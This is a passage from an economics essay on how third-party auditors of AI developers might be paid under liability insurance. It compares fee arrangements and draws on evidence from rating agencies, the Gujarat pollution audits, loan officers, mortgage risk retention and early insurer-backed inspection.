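The proposals do not distinguish between several arrangements that give the auditor very different reasons to be strict. To compare them, suppose an insurer covers 20 AI developers for up to $10 million each and charges each of them $500,000 a year. It collects $10 million in premiums and spends $2 million on expenses. After an honest audit, each developer has a 3% chance of causing a $10 million claim that year, so the insurer expects $6 million in claims and a $2 million profit. Now suppose an auditor passes one developer that should have failed, and that developer's chance of a claim rises to 8%. The insurer's expected claims rise by 5% of $10 million, or $500,000.

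**The insurer audits.** The insurer sends its own employees, as in the simplest version of Weil's plan. The developer cannot dismiss them, though it can look for another insurer. The insurer bears the whole $500,000, except any part it has passed on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. A salaried inspector bears none of it, so the insurer still has to give its staff a reason to be careful.

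**The insurer hires an auditor for a flat fee.** An outside firm receives, say, $100,000 per audit whatever happens afterwards. The insurer, rather than the developer, can dismiss it. A lenient audit doesn't reduce the firm's fee, but the firm may lose the insurer's future work. An insurer can judge auditors better than bond investors could judge rating agencies, because it sees the claims from every developer it covers and can compare the firms that passed them. Electrical testing began in a similar way. Weil recounts that fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL in 1894, and that those insurers paid for its mistakes.

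Loss-linked pay in the strict sense makes the auditor's fee vary with claims, and a contract can do this in several ways. A bonus rewards the auditor if claims stay below a target. A profit commission gives it a share of the underwriting profit. A deferral lets the insurer hold back part of the fee until it has seen the claims, while a clawback requires the auditor to return money it has already received. Deferral is safer for the insurer, because the auditor may have spent the money or gone bankrupt by the time a clawback falls due.

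Suppose the auditor checks all 20 developers and receives a profit commission of 5%. In a year without claims, the insurer makes $8 million and the auditor receives $400,000. A single claim turns the profit into a $2 million loss, and the auditor receives no commission. The lenient audit therefore reduces the auditor's pay only if it leads to a claim in a year when none of the other 19 developers has one. There is a 5% chance that it leads to a claim and a 56% chance that none of the others has one, so its average cost to the auditor is 5% × 56% × $400,000, or about $11,000, compared with $500,000 for the insurer.

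Claims cost the auditor little, partly because its share is small and partly because a commission cannot fall below zero. Once the year's first claim has reduced the commission to zero, further claims that year cost the auditor nothing. Contracts can partly correct this by carrying the insurer's losses forward against later commissions, but after a very bad year the auditor might prefer to give up the contract.

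**The auditor can carry part of the risk** by paying a fixed share of every claim. At 5%, each $10 million claim costs it $500,000 and the lenient audit costs it $25,000 on average. Its losses are limited only by its own wealth, and it still owes its share of claims on past audits after the insurer has dismissed it. But two claims would bankrupt an auditor with $1 million. It would then be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay its share of further claims and so would have no financial reason to avoid them. The auditor may also need an insurer's licence, since it is selling a small amount of insurance.

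| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the auditor | Average direct cost of the lenient audit to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the auditor | Developer | None |
| Insurer's employees audit | Insurer | None |
| Insurer pays a flat fee | Insurer | None |
| Insurer pays a 5% profit commission | Insurer | $11,000 |
| Auditor pays 5% of every claim | Insurer, but the auditor still owes for past audits | $25,000 |

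Replacing the client who can dismiss the auditor is thus a separate reform from making the auditor pay for mistakes, and AIUC's plan does only the second. If AIUC charged $100,000 for a certificate and received the profit commission in the example, refusing the certificate would cost it about nine times as much as granting it wrongly. A larger commission would narrow the gap, as would the threat of losing its insurers altogether, which Kvist thought would put AIUC out of business.

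### Earlier schemes for auditors and rating agencies

Reformers had worked on most of these arrangements before anyone applied them to AI. After the Enron scandal, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed financial statement insurance. A company would insure its shareholders against losses caused by false accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the premium and the amount of cover, so a high premium for little cover would suggest that the insurer doubted the accounts. The auditor could still work for a flat fee, but its client would be the insurer instead of the company.

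In *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009), the law professor John Patrick Hunt argues that an agency has no reputation for rating a type of security it has never rated before, so it risks little by rating one badly. He proposes making agencies return their profits on a new type of security if the ratings turn out to be poor, unless they warned investors at the time. Under this rule, which he calls "disclose or disgorge", nobody would have to prove that an agency had lied or been careless.

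Hunt's rule needs a test of poor ratings, and he suggested two. One uses the accuracy ratio, which the agencies already publish. It is 1 if all the defaults came from the lowest-rated securities, and 0 if the grades had no connection with defaults. Moody's one-year ratio for structured products had dropped to 77.2% by the end of 2007, 9 points below its historical average. A regulator would check whether the ratio for a new product was significantly lower than the ratio for ordinary bonds. The other test checks whether a grade implies the same default rate for every type of product. If AAA bonds default at 0.01% a year with a standard deviation of 0.002%, a new product's AAA securities would fail the test if their default rate was above 0.014%, or if it was below 0.006%, because the agency would have been too harsh.

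Because one default may be bad luck, Hunt would test whole groups of ratings, such as all of S&P's 2006 ratings of mortgage CDOs. He saw that agencies would try to define the groups so that good ratings hid bad ones, so he wanted the regulator to set the groups in advance. The regulator could also hold the fees in escrow, where the agency could not touch them, until the results were in. Making an agency return its profits is enough of a penalty only if the test catches every case. An agency that expects to escape half the time still gains by issuing bad ratings, so Hunt suggested taking back a multiple of the profits in such cases.

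Hunt suggested two possible reasons why no agency had offered such a guarantee by contract. Agencies may not have depended on their reputation for accuracy, or investors may have been too numerous to demand a guarantee together, while issuers provided most of the agencies' revenue. An insurer does not face the second problem because it is a single buyer of audits and can write the clause into the contract itself.

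After the crisis, Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson proposed paying rating agencies in the debt they rated. An agency that accepted $500,000 of a bond as its fee would lose $250,000 if the bond fell to half its value. The law professor John Coffee, in *Ratings Reform* (2011), objected that the incentive would disappear if the agency could sell the bonds at once, and that a ban on selling would leave it short of cash for salaries. An academic quoted anonymously in GlobalCapital's *Make the rating agencies put their money behind their ratings* suggested paying only part of the fee in bonds, which would ease the cash shortage but weaken the incentive. An agency paid a fixed dollar amount of bonds might also rate too harshly, because a low grade would reduce the bonds' price and give it more of them.

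Rhee (2014), in *Incentivizing Credit Rating Agencies under the Issuer Pay Model*, proposes that issuers keep paying the agencies but that the agencies compete for part of the money. Moody's, S&P and Fitch would each put a fixed share of revenue, for example 5%, into a pool, and an independent body would periodically award the pool to the agency with the most accurate ratings. Because the firms differ in size, Rhee limits what each can win from the others. If 5% of revenue comes to 120, 100 and 50, the largest agency puts in only 100, to match the second. All three compete for 150, three times the smallest contribution, and the two larger ones compete for the remaining 100. If the smallest agency has the most accurate ratings, it collects 150, and the more accurate of the other two collects 100 and breaks even.

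The contest's prize depends less on luck than a payment based on total losses would. A housing crash that no agency could have foreseen hurts the records of all three, but one of them still wins. However, if all three relax their standards together, the pool goes to the least bad. Rhee doubted that the agencies could collude, and argued that they were profitable enough to afford much more than 5%. He also pointed out that shareholders could avoid the risk by owning all three firms. Those shareholders would have no reason to care which one won, so the pressure would have to come from managers.

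*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) works out the ideal outcome-based fee for a rating agency that might be lazy but does not take bribes. The more effort the agency puts into judging whether a project is good, the more often it is right. Nobody can observe the effort, so the fee can depend only on the rating and on what happens to the project. The fee also cannot be negative, because the agency cannot be made to pay out money.

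The best contract pays for whichever outcome is the strongest evidence of effort. Suppose 60% of projects are good, and that good projects succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 40%. A careful agency rates nine in ten projects correctly, while a careless one guesses at random. Investors finance only projects with high ratings. A high rating followed by success occurs 50% of the time if the agency is careful and 35% if it is careless, so the contract should pay only for that outcome. With a fee of $100,000, being careful raises the agency's expected pay by about $15,000. But investors pay a careful agency about $50,000 on average, because a careless one would still earn the fee 35% of the time.

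If good projects are rare (below 40% in this example), the best contract pays the agency only for low ratings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh assume at this stage that the agency cannot misreport what it finds, because otherwise it would reject every project. In every case, the agency earns nothing for a high rating followed by failure. Loss-linked pay applies the same rule to audits, with an insurance claim counting as the failure.

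This rule causes trouble when the agency has to rate the project again, because refusing all further pay after a mistake gives the agency the strongest incentive to get the first rating right but no reason to work on the second. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find that the best compromise still pays too little after a mistake, which makes agencies slow to admit one. An AI auditor that had already lost its bonus for the year would likewise have little reason to investigate new warnings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also warn against reading their fees literally, since they use them as a simple way to represent reputation, which lets an agency that predicts well charge more in future.

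### How much of the loss an auditor would have to bear

Strausz's certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the bribe. Strausz did not consider a certifier that shares in the losses, but it is easy to add one to his condition. Let s be the share of the loss that the auditor bears, and π the chance that the loss reaches it. Assume for now that the loss equals the largest bribe, 1 − p. A bribe is then worth λ(1 − p) to the auditor, less an expected penalty of πs(1 − p), so λ − πs takes the place of λ:

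(λ − πs)(1 − p) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

The table uses the fee at which a sole certifier is hardest to bribe, p = 0.293, with λ = 1 and free checking.

| Expected share of the loss, πs | Patience needed, δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.854 |
| 0.05 | 0.847 |
| 0.25 | 0.814 |
| 0.50 | 0.745 |
| 0.60 | 0.700 |
| 0.75 | 0.593 |

An expected share of 5% hardly changes how patient an auditor must be to stay honest. An auditor with δ = 0.7 values a dollar next period at 70 cents. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that means each period lasts nearly four years, so reputation is a weak restraint. To keep this auditor honest, πs must reach about 0.6. The auditor must bear 60% of the loss if the loss is certain to reach it, and 75% if the chance is 80%. If the chance is below 60%, even bearing the whole loss is not enough. These figures assume that the auditor pays at the same time as it takes the bribe.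 If it pays one period later, it discounts the penalty too, and πs must reach about 0.86.

Claims against AI developers may be rare but much larger than the bribe, so the auditor's expected penalty should be compared with the value of a false certificate to the developer. In the 20-developer example, the lenient audit added $500,000 to expected claims. Suppose the false certificate is also worth $500,000 to the developer, and the auditor's future profits bear the same proportion to the bribe as in Strausz's market. The auditor's expected penalty would then have to be $300,000 to deter the bribe, but it is $11,000 under the profit commission and $25,000 under the 5% share of claims.

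To reach $300,000, the auditor would have to pay 60% of every claim. One claim would cost it $6 million, or three years of flat fees from all 20 developers. Honest auditors would pay too, because even a well-run developer has a 3% chance of a claim each year. Their average cost would be $180,000 per developer per year, so the fee would have to rise from $100,000 to at least $280,000, plus something for the risk. The auditor would then be mainly an insurer, and Weil's simplest arrangement, in which the insurer does the auditing, would achieve the same result without a second company.

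The penalty needed to deter an auditor depends on how much the developer gains from a false pass. If the developer gained only $50,000, an expected penalty of $30,000 would be enough, and the auditor would face that penalty if it bore 6% of claims. If the false pass let the developer release a valuable product months earlier and was worth $5 million, the penalty would have to be $3 million. That is six times the entire expected loss, so no ordinary share of claims could deter the auditor.

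Lowering λ, the value of a bribe to the auditor, is cheaper than raising s. The insurer could bar the auditor from doing other work for the developers it audits or hiring out its staff to them. If such rules halved λ to 0.5, then in the case where the false pass is worth $500,000, πs would need to be only 0.1. The auditor would bear 10% of each claim, or $1 million, and an honest auditor would expect to pay $30,000 per developer per year.

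## What happened when inspectors, lenders and raters were made to pay for errors

These calculations assume that an auditor weighs a penalty against a bribe as rationally as the certifier in Strausz's model. No published trial appears to have tested this by tying auditors' pay to an insurer's losses. But researchers have studied several groups of people who lost money when their judgments proved wrong, and two of the studies were randomised experiments.

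### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably did not take them all.

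Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Of all 473 plants covered by the audit rule for smaller factories in two industrial regions, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to the new one, which changed several things at once. The researchers assigned each of these 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

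Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise rechecks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits, but the rechecks put the true figure at 56%, so 29% of all readings were false passes. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the rechecks.

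Under the new system, auditors reported that 67% of readings passed, and rechecks found that 62% did. False passes fell by about 80%, from 29 in every hundred readings to 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new rules, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

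About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen the waste will take out of a river, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30, so a fall of that size would still leave the average one far over the limit.

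Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. The average reduction also depends on a few control plants with extreme readings, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reason to think the readings were genuine, because the plants had a record of violations.

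More inspection without better incentives did less than the audit reform. The team's report to its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a parallel experiment that doubled the regulator's own visits from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The estimated effect of the audit reform was about twice as large, but both estimates are imprecise.

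### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment does not show which of the changes made auditors honest, because every plant under the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each change separately and doubted that some would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor if it could still choose its own. A higher fee without rechecks would pay the auditor more for the same false report.

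Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. During the first year, reported pollution at the plants under the new system drifted down, presumably because they were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The jump remained under several assumptions about the underlying trend. Duflo and colleagues took this as evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect.

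This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study because the study did not randomize who received accuracy pay or when. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed for these auditors at the turn of the year, but at least one other thing did. The researchers had applied the pay formula to the first year's readings to show each auditor how it worked, so auditors also learned how far off they had been and that their accuracy was being measured. Auditors under the new system were also already reporting higher pollution in the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy.

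Unlike loss-linked pay, the Gujarat scheme also measured errors directly. A recheck could expose a false reading within days, whether or not the pollution had hurt anyone. In the earlier example of an insurer with 20 AI developers, a developer that should have failed had an 8% chance of causing a claim that year, so a false pass would usually cost the auditor nothing. Auditors in Gujarat also had more at stake relative to their fees. The gap between the top and bottom rates was 17,500 rupees, or 39% of the average fee, while the lenient audit in the example cost the auditor about $11,000 on a $100,000 fee.

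The Gujarat experiment therefore strongly supports taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party and checking the auditor's work. It also gives some support to paying auditors by results, provided the results come from rechecks. Duflo and colleagues warn that two years may be too short to see the reform decay, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

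### Loan officers who lost money on bad loans

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) tested what happens when pay depends on losses, in an experiment with just over 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers judged real applications for small business loans of roughly $3,000 to $10,000, which a bank had already processed. The researchers knew how each loan had turned out, but the officers did not.

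In each session an officer judged six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the bank had turned down. The researchers assigned a pay scheme at random. The table gives the three main schemes in rupees per decision. The last two columns show what an officer would earn in a session by approving everything or by judging every application correctly, if the rejected application counts as a bad loan.

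| Scheme | Good loan approved | Bad loan approved | Loan declined | Pay for approving all six | Pay for perfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Strong incentive | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

A careful officer earns only 20 rupees more than a careless one under the weak scheme, but 200 rupees more under the strong one, which is more than the wages for an hour and a half of work. Under the volume bonus, which resembles the rating agencies' fees before 2008, the careful officer earns 40 rupees less than the careless one.

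The officers responded much as economists would expect. Under the strong scheme, they read more of each file. In sessions where they had to buy most sections of the file out of their own allowance, they read about one more section than the average of four. Officers under the strong scheme were also 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted, and they approved only slightly fewer loans overall. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or about 3% of a typical loan. Under the volume bonus, the approval rate rose by 8 percentage points from a base of 71%, and officers approved more of the bad loans.

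Pay also affected how officers scored applications for credit risk. Officers on the volume bonus gave higher scores to the same loans, even though the researchers had told them that the scores would not affect their pay or be reviewed. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether these officers had looked less hard, wanted their scores to match their approvals, or had persuaded themselves that the loans were safer. Self-persuasion would fit Hill's account of the rating agencies' analysts. An auditor who is paid more for passing clients may likewise see fewer problems without being bribed.

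But the officers did not approve everything under the volume bonus, although that would have earned them the most. Younger officers, who had longer careers ahead of them, put in more effort under every scheme. Effort also varied more between officers than between schemes. An officer in the top quarter for effort read about 45% more of the file than one in the bottom quarter, while moving from the weak to the strong scheme increased reading by 23%. An insurer might therefore gain as much by choosing its auditors well as by redesigning their contracts.

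### What a three-month delay did

In some sessions, Cole and colleagues promised the same pay but delivered it 90 days later. The delay matters a great deal for loss-linked pay because an insurer must wait for claims before it can settle the auditor's bonus.

The delay removed most of the incentive to look carefully. In sessions where officers had to pay for information, those on the strong scheme bought about 1.2 more sections of the file than officers on the weak scheme who were paid the same day, if they were also paid that day. If they had to wait three months, they bought about 0.5 fewer. The researchers put the fall in effort from delay at between 5% and 14%, depending on the comparison. Loan profits also seemed to fall, but for the strong scheme the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

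When the volume bonus was delayed, officers still approved many loans, but the loans were more profitable than when it was paid immediately. Deferring an auditor's pay may therefore limit the harm from a bad incentive, even though it also weakens a good one.

The three-month result may not hold over the years that a liability claim can take. The participants were individuals, who may have needed the cash sooner or doubted they would be around to collect it later. An audit firm can borrow and plan further ahead. But employees write the firm's reports, and deferred pay will not affect them unless the firm passes it on to them.

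Some officers received 200 rupees at the start of the session, which they could lose through bad decisions. As with a clawback, this made the threat of a negative payment real. These officers seemed to read a little more and approve slightly fewer loans, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance, and profits hardly changed.

The strong scheme succeeded partly because it rewarded good loans as well as penalizing bad ones. Officers earned nothing for declining an application, so they could expect to gain by approving any loan they thought had more than a two-thirds chance of being good. If the scheme had kept the 100-rupee penalty but dropped the 50-rupee reward, their best policy would have been to refuse everyone. Similarly, an auditor who pays a share of every claim and receives the same fee for a pass as for a fail does best by failing everyone. The profit commission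 from the earlier example is better in this respect, because the auditor earns more when the insurer has more premiums as well as when it has fewer claims.

The experiment does not test the central problem of capture, because the officers never met the borrowers, and no borrower could choose an officer, dismiss one or offer a favour. One in six applications had ended in default, so careless officers often lost money through their mistakes. The results show that professionals review more carefully when losses cost them money quickly and regularly, but not how large a penalty would have to be to outweigh a client's threat to go elsewhere.

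### Sellers who kept the first losses

Mortgage securities offer evidence on a much larger scale. Some of the companies that assembled them kept the bottom tranche, while the lenders who had made the loans often kept nothing. In *Works of Friction?*, Demiroglu and James (2009) compared 526 deals made from Alt-A loans between 2003 and 2007. In about half, a single lender had made all the loans and was usually also the deal's sponsor, so the firm that approved the borrowers also stood to lose first.

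By August 2009, deals whose sponsor was connected with the lenders had lost 2.1% of their original value on average, while deals with no such connection had lost 4.4%. Part of the gap arose because the unconnected deals held riskier loans. After adjusting for borrowers' credit scores, house prices and other known risks, Demiroglu and James put the difference at 0.76 percentage points. James (2010), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the impression that the whole gap remained after these adjustments, but the figures in Demiroglu and James's working paper contradict that.

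A gap of 0.76 points is still nearly a quarter of the average loss. It was widest for loans with little paperwork, where the lender's own judgment mattered most, and it existed by July 2006, before house prices fell. The published version, *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?* (2012), reports the same pattern in default rates. Investors seem to have noticed, since they accepted lower interest on deals in which the lender and the sponsor were the same firm.

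Demiroglu and James did not observe what each sponsor kept. They inferred exposure to losses from the corporate connection, but a lender that sells its own loans may simply know them better. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) reviews later studies that measured retained stakes more directly or examined the Dodd-Frank Act's rule that securitisers keep at least 5% of the credit risk. Most found that deals performed better when the seller kept more risk. The rule also reduced the number of commercial mortgage deals.

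James reasoned that 5% should be enough because the sponsors in the Alt-A study kept 3% or less. But those sponsors held the first losses, and such a stake can lose far more than an equal share of every tranche. If a $1 billion pool loses $20 million, a sponsor that kept the bottom 3% loses the whole $20 million, while one that kept 3% of every tranche loses $600,000. Investors seem to value first-loss retention. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019), in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, found that commercial mortgage deals in which the retained stake consisted entirely of first losses could pay lower interest.

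The same choice arises in an auditor's contract. An auditor that pays 5% of each claim owes $500,000 on a $10 million claim but only $50,000 on a $1 million claim. An auditor that pays the first $500,000 of each claim owes the full $500,000 in both cases, so it has a much stronger reason to prevent the smaller accidents, which are likely to be more common. But once a claim passes $500,000, that auditor has no further reason to limit its size.

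### How people escape the losses they are supposed to bear

A stake in the losses gives investors a reason to be careful only while they hold it. *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?* (Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani, 2019) examines commercial mortgage securities, whose first-loss tranches went to specialist investors who knew the loans well. Other investors relied on these specialists to reject bad pools. The growth of CDOs let the specialists resell their tranches without other investors being able to see it.

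Where the specialists sold more of the first-loss tranche to CDOs within 12 months of the deal, the senior tranches were more likely to default later. The specialists might have sold more because the loans were bad, so Ashcraft and colleagues also compared specialists whose access to CDO money differed for reasons unrelated to the loans, and the result held. An auditor who bears a share of an insurer's claims could similarly shed that risk by buying insurance against its own losses or selling its contract to an investor. The Dodd-Frank Act forbids securitisers to hedge or transfer the risk they must keep, and an insurer would need a similar ban in the auditor's contract.

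Keeping the stake also gives the holder a reason to manage the figures. Broxterman and colleagues examined securities made from short-term loans on commercial buildings, a market with more than $100 billion issued by 2021. The sponsors keep about 18% of each deal on average, including all of the first losses, far more than the law requires. If too many loans go bad, contractual tests divert cash from the sponsor to the senior investors.

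Sponsors in this market often bought failing loans back from the deal at full price, so the sponsors took the losses, which never appeared in the security's record. When the sponsor also controlled the companies that managed the loans, borrowers received more modifications and fewer loans officially defaulted. Sponsors could also put off new appraisals that would have caused a deal to fail its tests. Investors have not been hurt so far. The buybacks protect them, and are arguably what a sponsor with money at stake ought to do. Broxterman and colleagues worry that sponsors will run out of money for buybacks, and that investors will then learn of the losses all at once.

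Control over bad loans can also work in investors' favour. *Conflicts of Interest and Securitization*, a study of 357 commercial mortgage deals, found that conflicts eased when the company that handled defaults also owned the first-loss tranche. That company lost money if it mishandled a default, whereas the sponsors that Broxterman and colleagues studied could also influence when a loss became official. An auditor who lost pay with each claim would benefit if claims came late or never, and might be slow to report an incident that a customer had not yet noticed. The insurer could reduce this danger by making someone else responsible for investigating incidents.

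### Insurance agents paid by loss ratio

Insurers already tie some agents' and brokers' pay to claims. Independent agents and brokers earn a commission on the premiums of customers they bring in. Many insurers add a contingent commission, a bonus that depends on the loss ratio of all the customers the agent has brought in, the amount of business, or both.

For example, an agent brings an insurer $2 million in premiums a year, and the insurer promises a bonus of 2% of those premiums, or $40,000, if the loss ratio stays below 50%. A risky customer then applies for a policy with a $20,000 premium, on which the agent would earn the ordinary 12% commission, or $2,400. The agent gains by turning the customer away only if the policy would raise the chance of missing the target by more than six percentage points, since 6% of $40,000 is $2,400.

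Contingent commissions are the closest existing match to loss-linked pay, because the insurer pays an outside agent who knows more about the customer than it does, and pays less when claims are high. In *The Economics of Insurance Intermediaries* (2006), J. David Cummins and Neil Doherty argued that these commissions align the agent's interests with the insurer's. An insurer that trusts the agent's selection can bid with less fear of winning customers its competitors have rightly avoided. Laureen Regan and Anne Kleffner later compared American property and liability insurers and found that those using contingent commissions tended to have better underwriting results.

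But no one assigned the commissions at random. An insurer that manages its agents carefully may also set its prices carefully, and good agents may prefer insurers that offer a bonus for good results. The comparison also doesn't show whether agents helped customers become safer or sent their worst customers elsewhere. Both improve one insurer's loss ratio, but only the first reduces the total number of accidents. An AI auditor paid this way could raise its income by avoiding risky developers, who would then look for cover from an insurer that asked fewer questions.

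In October 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Marsh, then the world's largest insurance broker. He alleged that Marsh had steered clients towards the insurers that paid it the most in contingent commissions and had arranged sham bids to make those insurers' prices look competitive. The following January, Marsh agreed to pay its clients $850 million. Many of its agreements rewarded the volume of business as well as its profitability, so the case is not a fair test of pay based on losses alone. It does show that money from an insurer can corrupt an adviser whom customers rely on. An AI auditor's report has readers besides the insurer, including the developer's customers and the public, and paying the auditor from the insurer's profits gives it no reason to warn them of harms that the policy excludes.

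### When penalties make raters too harsh

Anyone designing penalties for lenient auditors also has to consider that the penalties might make them too strict. The Dodd-Frank Act provides some evidence, because it exposed rating agencies to more legal and regulatory risk without changing who paid them. The attempt to make agencies liable as experts failed, but the act gave the SEC more power over them and made them easier to sue. An investor now had only to allege facts suggesting that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate.

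In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the act and found no sign that the ratings had become more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings than before to comparable companies, and they issued more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for bonds that did not default. Investors also learned less from the agencies' downgrades. The changes were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had the most reputation to protect.

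Dimitrov, Palia and Tang explain this with the economist Stephen Morris's theory of reputation, in which an adviser who fears looking biased slants the advice the other way. If critics suspect an agency of flattering issuers, a low rating is the safe choice even when the evidence favours a higher one. Investors who know this learn little from a low rating.

The rise in false warnings is not strong evidence by itself. Most speculative bonds never default, so an agency that lowers its grades for good reasons will also record more false warnings. The smaller price response to downgrades is stronger evidence, since a downgrade based on new information should still have moved prices. But the study compares two periods, and the agencies faced fierce public criticism in the second one regardless of the law. The study includes checks meant to rule out the business cycle as an explanation, but the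 act covered every large agency, so none could serve as a comparison.

The study covered corporate bonds, whose ratings had been fairly reliable before the crisis. The law may have made agencies more careful with mortgage securities and other structured products, which the study did not cover. Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of penalties that apply to only one kind of error. An AI auditor who faces heavy losses for passing a bad system and none for failing a good one may fail both, and an insurer would then learn little from its reports about which developers are dangerous.

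Contracts can reduce this danger by penalising both leniency and harshness. Hunt's rule for new securities would have done so, and the strong scheme for loan officers paid them nothing for refusing a loan. In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus for matching the recheck, so exaggerating a plant's pollution was no safer than hiding it. An insurer's claims cannot show whether an auditor was too harsh, because a developer that the auditor wrongly refused never enters the insurer's records.

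### How close the evidence comes to the proposal

The table ranks the evidence by how closely it matches a proposal to pay outside auditors according to an insurer's losses, with most weight on what the pay depended on. If independence from the audited party had the most weight, the evidence from Gujarat would come first.

| Who made the judgment | What cost them money | Did the judged party have influence over them? | Kind of evidence |
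|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance agents | The insurer's claims | Yes, customers choose their agent | Comparison of insurers |
| Indian loan officers | Loan defaults | No | Randomised experiment |
| Gujarat pollution auditors | Disagreement with rechecks | Yes under the old system, much less under the new one | Randomised experiment on the whole package |
| Mortgage lenders and sponsors | Losses on their own deals | They were judging their own loans | Comparison of deals |
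| Rating agencies after 2010 | Lawsuits and regulation | Yes, issuers choose and pay them | Before and after a new law |

The closest match to tying auditors' pay to insurers' losses has some of the weakest evidence. The two randomised experiments each test part of the arrangement. In one, loan officers bore losses but had no client to please. In the other, auditors had clients to please but didn't bear losses. Neither shows what an auditor does when pleasing a client now could mean bearing a loss much later.

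An insurer could run that experiment. It could assign auditors to its customers at random, pay some of them a flat fee and others a fee that depends on claims, and send a second team to repeat a sample of both groups' tests. The insurer would then learn within weeks which auditors were lenient, without waiting for claims. To test whether auditors favor clients who choose them, it could also let a random half of the customers choose their own auditor. The Gujarat experiment had 473 plants and several pollutants to measure at each, but few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so the insurer's trial would have to include the much larger number of businesses that build products on them.

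## Whether insurers want strict audits

An insurer would pay for such a trial only if it expected stricter auditors to raise its profits. Loss-linked pay gives the auditor the insurer's incentives, so the auditor will be only as strict as the insurer has reason to want.

An insurer's profit rises at first when its customers become safer, but competition may later reduce it. The insurer in the earlier example collects $10 million from 20 AI developers, expects $6 million in claims, spends $2 million on expenses and keeps $2 million as profit. If strict audits halve the developers' accidents, expected claims fall to $3 million and profit rises to $5 million. Competitors will then offer the safer developers lower prices. Suppose premiums fall until expenses and profit are each 20% of premiums, as they were at the start. The insurer now collects $5 million, pays $3 million in claims and earns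 $1 million, half of what it earned before the audits. To earn more than it did then, it would have to more than double its business at the lower price, or keep competitors from learning which customers are safe.

### Boilers, wiring and cars

Some insurers found ways around this problem. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after exploding boilers on the steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people. It sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterward, so they could find a corroded plate or a stuck valve before it caused an accident. A repair cost little compared with an explosion.

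Boiler insurers traditionally spent more of each premium on inspection than on claims. Customers were mainly buying the inspectors' work, so the insurers' income did not shrink in proportion to the number of explosions. Explosions became rare, but over the same decades steel improved, engineers published a national boiler code and states made inspection compulsory, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the insurers caused.

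Fire insurers met a different obstacle when electric wiring spread in the 1890s. If one insurer had tested every new lamp and cable at its own expense, its competitors would have benefited from the results. So insurers backed a shared laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became UL. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American states and towns now adopt its model codes. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes their adoption to insurers grading how strictly each community enforces the codes and setting prices accordingly.

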